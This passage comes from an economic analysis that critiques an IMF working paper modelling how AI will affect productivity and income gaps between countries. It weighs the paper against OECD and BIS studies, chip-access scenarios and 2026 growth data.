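Richer countries were bound to get larger productivity gains in the model because they score higher on both measures and the first equation multiplies the two together. GIMF could have overturned this only through very large trade effects. The claim in the working paper's abstract that its results "show that AI will exacerbate cross-country income inequality" is therefore too strong. The model does estimate how large the divergence would be if the scaling is right.

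Other research suggests that the scaling has the right direction. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, another IMF working paper, Imam and Temple (2026) studied 1,097 five-year periods across many countries. Countries took an average of 16 years to leave the lowest group for capital per worker, but 44 years to leave the lowest group for TFP. Poor countries can evidently buy machines faster than they can learn to use them well. Countries with below-median human capital took an average of 79 years to leave the lowest productivity group, compared with 28 years for those above the median. Imam and Temple treat schooling as a marker for a wider set of capabilities that includes management, finance and infrastructure, and they do not claim that it causes the difference. Those capabilities are close to what the preparedness index is meant to measure. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues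 at the OECD also expect poorer countries to benefit less, because they have few knowledge-intensive services and inadequate digital infrastructure (*AI and the global productivity divide*).

The size of the effect is much harder to defend. The first equation gives a country with half the preparedness score half the gain, as if preparedness were a quantity like tonnes of steel, but the zero point of an index is a convention. If the IMF had published the same scores on a scale from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, every country would keep its rank, but low-income countries would have 76 percent of America's preparedness instead of 45 percent, and their TFP gain would be about 1.9 percent instead of 1.2. Preparedness accounts for about 60 percent of the proportional gap in productivity between the two groups, so the choice of scale matters more than anything in the measurement of exposure. The model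 could also understate the gap, if AI is of little use to a country without reliable electricity and internet access.

Preparedness also stays fixed in the high and low scenarios, so the model leaves out the most hopeful possibility for poor countries, which is that AI helps them catch up. Imam and Temple argue that this would happen if AI made existing knowledge easier to learn, adapt and apply. Their example is fishermen in Kerala, India, who began using mobile phones to compare prices at different markets before landing their catch. The phones spread fast and needed little local research because they solved a specific problem. The model multiplies every gain by existing preparedness, so it can't capture cases like this, where a tool is valuable because expertise or information is scarce.

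Cerutti and colleagues list several limits. GIMF has no unemployment, groups very different industries into just three sectors, and leaves out the reorganisation that firms often need before AI is useful. It also leaves out an early slump in productivity like the one that occurred when factories switched from steam to electricity. On the slump, they reply that preparedness already reflects how ready each country is to adopt AI. This only partly answers the problem, because preparedness changes the size of a country's gain but cannot make it negative at first. They also report that their results hold under different assumptions about profit margins in the AI-intensive sector.

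Those margins matter less in GIMF than they should because the model has no foreign ownership, so each region's households receive all the profits from its firms. In reality, much of the profit from AI used in Senegal or Cambodia may go to shareholders in the United States. GDP counts output where firms produce it, regardless of who receives the income, so the income gap between countries could widen more than the GDP gap.

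## Adoption speed, access and the evidence so far

In its January 2026 update, the IMF says AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, depending on how fast firms adopt it and how much countries improve their readiness for it. The working paper cannot show the effect of faster adoption, because its model, GIMF, does not include the decision to adopt AI. Cerutti and colleagues describe their low scenario as one of slower adoption, but their two scenarios differ only in the size of the assumed productivity gain.

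### Slower adoption or smaller gains?

In both scenarios, three quarters of the ten-year gain in world TFP arrives in the first five years. The gain in the low scenario is a third of the gain in the high scenario at both five and ten years. World GDP follows with a lag, but AI still adds about one and a half times as much to yearly growth in the first half of the decade as in the second.

If firms adopted AI five years later than in the high scenario, world GDP in year ten would be up by 2.4 percent instead of nearly 4, and would reach the higher figure five years late. In the low scenario, productivity gains level off early, at a third of those in the high scenario. That describes a less useful technology, or one that most firms never adopt, rather than slow adoption.

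In the IMF's model, every region also starts to gain from AI at the same time. The paper's first equation multiplies the benchmark country's gain in each year by a fixed number, so Laos gains less than the United States, but in the same years. OECD economists expect some countries to gain later. Chaar and colleagues describe forthcoming OECD estimates for its members and the G20, in which AI adds as little as 0.05 to 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade in countries short of the skills and infrastructure AI needs. The larger gains come later, because few firms there will have built AI into their operations by then. If that is right, the gap between countries could be wider after ten years than in the IMF's model, but eventually narrower.

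In another OECD study that Chaar and colleagues summarise, Filippucci and colleagues do give figures for the speed of adoption in the G7 countries. They assume that American adoption rises over ten years by 23 percent if AI spreads like electricity, 40 percent if like earlier digital technology and 60 percent if like mobile phones. In the task-based formula the productivity gain is proportional to adoption, so the fastest path gives 2.6 times the gain of the slowest. The top of the IMF's range is eight times the bottom, so differences in speed of that size can't account for the whole range. The rest would have to come from readiness or from how much AI helps with each task.

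All these calculations also assume that AI raises productivity from the start. Productivity may instead fall at first, while firms retrain workers and reorganise production without yet getting more output (economists call this path a J-curve). Cerutti and colleagues leave this out, and so do Chaar and colleagues, who compare an economy before and after adoption and spread the difference evenly over ten years. With a J-curve, the smaller boost, or even a loss, would come in the first five years, the reverse of the timing in the IMF's model. The IMF usually uses "medium term" to mean roughly those years, so the 0.1 to 0.8 range is especially sensitive to a J-curve.

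The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* includes a scenario in which companies build more AI infrastructure than in the central forecast, and productivity gains are larger and come sooner, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) in the China Securities Journal (中国证券报). World GDP in 2029 is 0.6 percent above the central forecast, which adds about 0.2 points a year to growth over 2027–29. That is near the bottom of the range, even though IMF staff designed the scenario to be favourable. The increase is on top of any AI gains already in the central forecast, so it is not an estimate of AI's total effect.

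### Two policy scenarios

Cerutti and colleagues also ran two variations on the high scenario. In one, emerging markets other than China and low-income countries have trouble getting AI chips, data and software. Halving their access, from 1 to 0.5, halves their productivity gains and reduces their GDP gain by about 1 percentage point on average. Results for advanced economies and China hardly change. Emerging markets lose more than low-income countries do because their higher exposure and preparedness had given them larger gains. The US gain becomes more than three times that of low-income countries, up from twice.

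In the other variation, access stays at 1 and each group of countries raises its preparedness score to that of its best-prepared member. The score rises from 0.50 to 0.63 (Malaysia's level) in emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia; from 0.50 to 0.59 (Chile's level) in emerging Latin America, the Middle East and Africa; and from 0.38 to 0.48 in low-income countries. The 0.48 must come from a country outside the paper's low-income list, because the highest score on that list is Senegal's 0.40. The gap with rich countries narrows but does not close, and world GDP rises only marginally.

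If halving productivity gains lowers GDP by about 1 point, then raising them by 26 percent, as the access scenario's low-income target does, should add roughly half a point. That would raise the low-income gain from 2.7 percent to about 3.2 percent, narrowing the gap with the United States, whose gain is 5.4 percent.

Reform could not easily make up for lost access. The equation multiplies preparedness by access, so a region whose access falls by half, to 0.5, would have to double its preparedness to offset the loss. Low-income countries would have to go from 0.35 to 0.70, France's score. Emerging Asia would need a score of 1, while the highest on the paper's list is Singapore's 0.80.

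### Is 0.5 a realistic value for access?

Cerutti and colleagues do not derive the 0.5 from data. They were writing shortly after reports that the United States planned to limit exports of advanced AI chips country by country, and 0.5 is a convenient number for illustrating such limits. The Trump administration dropped that plan in May 2025. American chip controls in late 2026 aim mainly at China, the one emerging market that keeps full access in the scenario.

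Chip controls also restrict building AI more than using it. A company in Peru can send its queries to a data centre abroad, and Chaar and colleagues expect firms in poorer countries to rely largely on such cloud services. Distance slows the responses, which matters for real-time uses but much less for drafting a contract. When Chaar and colleagues wrote, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ran data centres in Africa.

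Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another reason to think 0.5 is too low. Cerutti and colleagues themselves saw some hope in the efficient model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and compared the opportunity with M-Pesa, the mobile payment system that let Kenyans do without bank branches. Chaar and colleagues report that in 2025, running a standard set of reasoning, maths and coding problems cost more than 900 euros with OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 69 percent, and as little as 20 euros with cheaper models, which scored 52 percent. Test scores don't measure productivity, but it is hard to see why a country like India or Brazil would lose half its gains from AI while it can use such models. The controls on China could still do some indirect harm if they slow the Chinese companies that produce many of the cheap models.

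In the poorest countries the main obstacles have little to do with export policy. A year of ChatGPT Plus, at 20 dollars a month, costs about 25 percent of average annual income in low-income countries and 10 percent in lower-middle-income ones. Only 47 percent of people in low-income countries have electricity, and 4G networks reach 17 percent of the rural population. Some 59 percent of people there have no formal schooling, while almost no chatbot users lack it. The preparedness index does cover infrastructure and skills, but it is an average, so a country can offset a poor score for infrastructure with a better one for regulation. A firm without power has no such option. The price of AI relative to income has no place in the equation at all, unless it counts as a limit on access, in which case the baseline value of 1 is too generous. (Age works in poorer countries' favour. About three quarters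 of workers in low-income countries are under 40, and Chaar and colleagues estimate that younger workforces raise adoption in low- and lower-middle-income countries by 5 to 10 percent.)

Adoption data suggest that these obstacles matter a great deal. Chaar and colleagues report that in May 2025, ChatGPT use per person was about ten times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. Use had grown quickly over the previous year in high- and middle-income countries, but it was still low in most lower-middle-income countries and close to zero in low-income ones. If productivity gains followed ChatGPT use, low-income countries would get about a tenth of the American gain in the IMF's high scenario, or 0.4 percent over ten years instead of about 1.2. That is probably too pessimistic, because the figures are more than a year old, cover a single product and include personal use. An early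 gap in adoption can also close within a decade, as it largely did for mobile phones.

### A first test on growth data

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has published the closest thing to a statistical test of the IMF's argument. In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2025) studied 16 industries in 56 economies, 29 of them advanced. They tested whether industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and education, outgrew those with low exposure, such as farming and construction, by a wider margin in countries better prepared for AI. Their regression removes the average growth of each country and each industry, so a boom across all of Vietnam, or in banking everywhere, would not affect the result.

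Gambacorta and colleagues found that when a country's AI preparedness is one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between a highly exposed industry (at the 90th percentile) and a barely exposed one (at the 10th) is about 2 percentage points wider. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.8 points. They then added up the industries in each country and estimated that AI's boost to growth was larger than in Cambodia, the country with the smallest boost, by an average of 0.6 points in advanced economies and 0.4 points in emerging and developing economies. They use Cambodia as the baseline because their regression removes national averages, so it cannot measure how much AI added to growth in any one country.

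The gap of 0.2 points is close to the one in the IMF's high scenario, where advanced economies gain about 0.15 points a year more than emerging markets. But this similarity is weak support for the IMF's estimate, because the two studies share their main inputs. Gambacorta and colleagues use the IMF's preparedness index, and both studies' exposure measures build on the same work by Felten and colleagues. If the index mostly measures how rich and well governed a country is, both studies would wrongly attribute the effects of wealth and good government to AI.

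Another problem is that the study covers growth from 2022 to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. In a McKinsey survey from April 2023, only a third of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI in even one part of the business. So little use seems far from enough to explain a 2-point difference in growth. Skilled services may have done well in rich countries that year for other reasons, such as the recovery from the pandemic. Gambacorta and colleagues control for industrial robots, but they don't report running the same regression on years before ChatGPT, which would help to show whether AI caused the difference.

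The 0.2 points are also a narrower result than they seem, because Gambacorta and colleagues simulated the same rise in preparedness in every country. The difference between the groups therefore comes entirely from their mix of industries. Luxembourg and Hong Kong gain the most, largely because of their financial sectors. The BIS classes Hong Kong and Singapore as emerging economies, and moving them to the advanced group, as the IMF's working paper does, would widen the gap.

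### AI spending and growth in 2026

AI has supported world growth in 2026 mainly through spending. In April, the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026) forecast growth of 3.1 percent for the year, and estimated that it would have been 3.4 percent without the war in the Middle East. The IMF lowered the forecast to 3.0 percent in its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) and raised it back to 3.1 percent in October. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, attributes the October upgrade largely to investment in AI infrastructure and reports especially large upgrades for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

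Few countries share in this growth. Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) quotes the October outlook as saying that growth "is being reallocated across countries" according to their exposure to the war and to demand for AI. About 47 percent of economies had their forecasts cut, according to Xinhua. The winners are also not the ones that the working paper's model would suggest:

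| Economy | Growth in 2026 (October forecast) | Region in the model | Ten-year GDP gain from AI, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 10.7% | Rest of the world | 2.2% |
| Vietnam | 8.4% | Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 3.0% |
| Malaysia | 5.2% | Emerging Asia, Central Asia and Russia | 3.0% |
| China | 4.5% | China | 3.5% |
| South Korea | 3.3% | Other advanced economies | 4.7% |
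| United States | 2.3% | United States | 5.4% |
| Euro area | 1.1% | EU and Switzerland | 4.4% |

The growth rates include everything that makes these economies grow, and Vietnam would be growing quickly without AI, so the changes from 2025 are more informative. Growth rises from 8.8 to 10.7 percent in Taiwan and from 1.1 to 3.3 percent in South Korea, according to IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). Taiwan is missing from the working paper's list of countries, and a note assigns every missing country to the "rest of the world" region. The model therefore places Taiwan, the economy that has gained most visibly from AI so far, in the region with the smallest modeled gain.

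The two patterns differ because spending on AI benefits the places that make the equipment, while productivity gains go to the places that use it. Taiwan and South Korea account for 62 percent of net trade in AI hardware. In the model, their factories have no special role, and the largest gains go to economies with many office workers and good infrastructure. The United States would benefit in both ways, but it imports much of its equipment. American technology spending grew strongly in the last quarter of 2025, but imports offset its effect on GDP.

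The IMF says that trade in AI hardware has grown "exponentially" as a share of world GDP, mostly because of rising prices rather than rising volumes. If a chip maker sells the same number of chips at twice the price, the value of trade doubles and the exporting country becomes richer, but productivity does not rise. The higher price also makes AI more expensive for everyone else to adopt.

The IMF sees little sign of the productivity gain so far. The October outlook, as quoted by IANS, contrasts large gains in studies of specific tasks with "the relatively modest effects observed in economy-wide data". These modest effects don't contradict the scenarios. The low scenario adds about 0.16 percentage points a year to world growth at first, which is too little to detect in a year or two of data that also include a war and an energy shock. The high scenario's 0.48 points should be easier to detect,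 but if productivity follows a J-curve, even a large eventual gain might not show up yet.

Inflation is no better a test of the model. The model predicts a modest early rise in inflation, and the October outlook says that spending on chips, data centres and power has added to price pressures. But the IMF attributes most of the increase in world inflation, from 4.1 percent in 2025 to 4.7 percent in 2026, to energy and food.

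### If markets lose confidence

Growth that comes from spending can reverse quickly. In January the IMF warned that disappointing productivity gains could lead companies to cut investment in AI and cause a prolonged fall in share prices. It cited a scenario from October 2025 in which a moderate correction in AI share prices, within a wider tightening of financial conditions, cuts world growth in 2026 by 0.4 points. That is slightly more than the 0.3 points that rapid adoption might have added in the same year. The 0.4 points cover the whole tightening, so the effect of AI shares alone must be smaller. But a larger slump that the IMF simulated in April reduces world output by three times as much.

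The October outlook still lists a reassessment of AI among the main risks. On the day it came out, investors sold AI-related shares across Asia, and South Korea's main share index closed 5.5 percent lower. The IMF expects that a slump in AI investment would spread first through trade to the economies that export the hardware. Tighter financial conditions would then raise borrowing costs elsewhere, including in countries that gained nothing from the boom.
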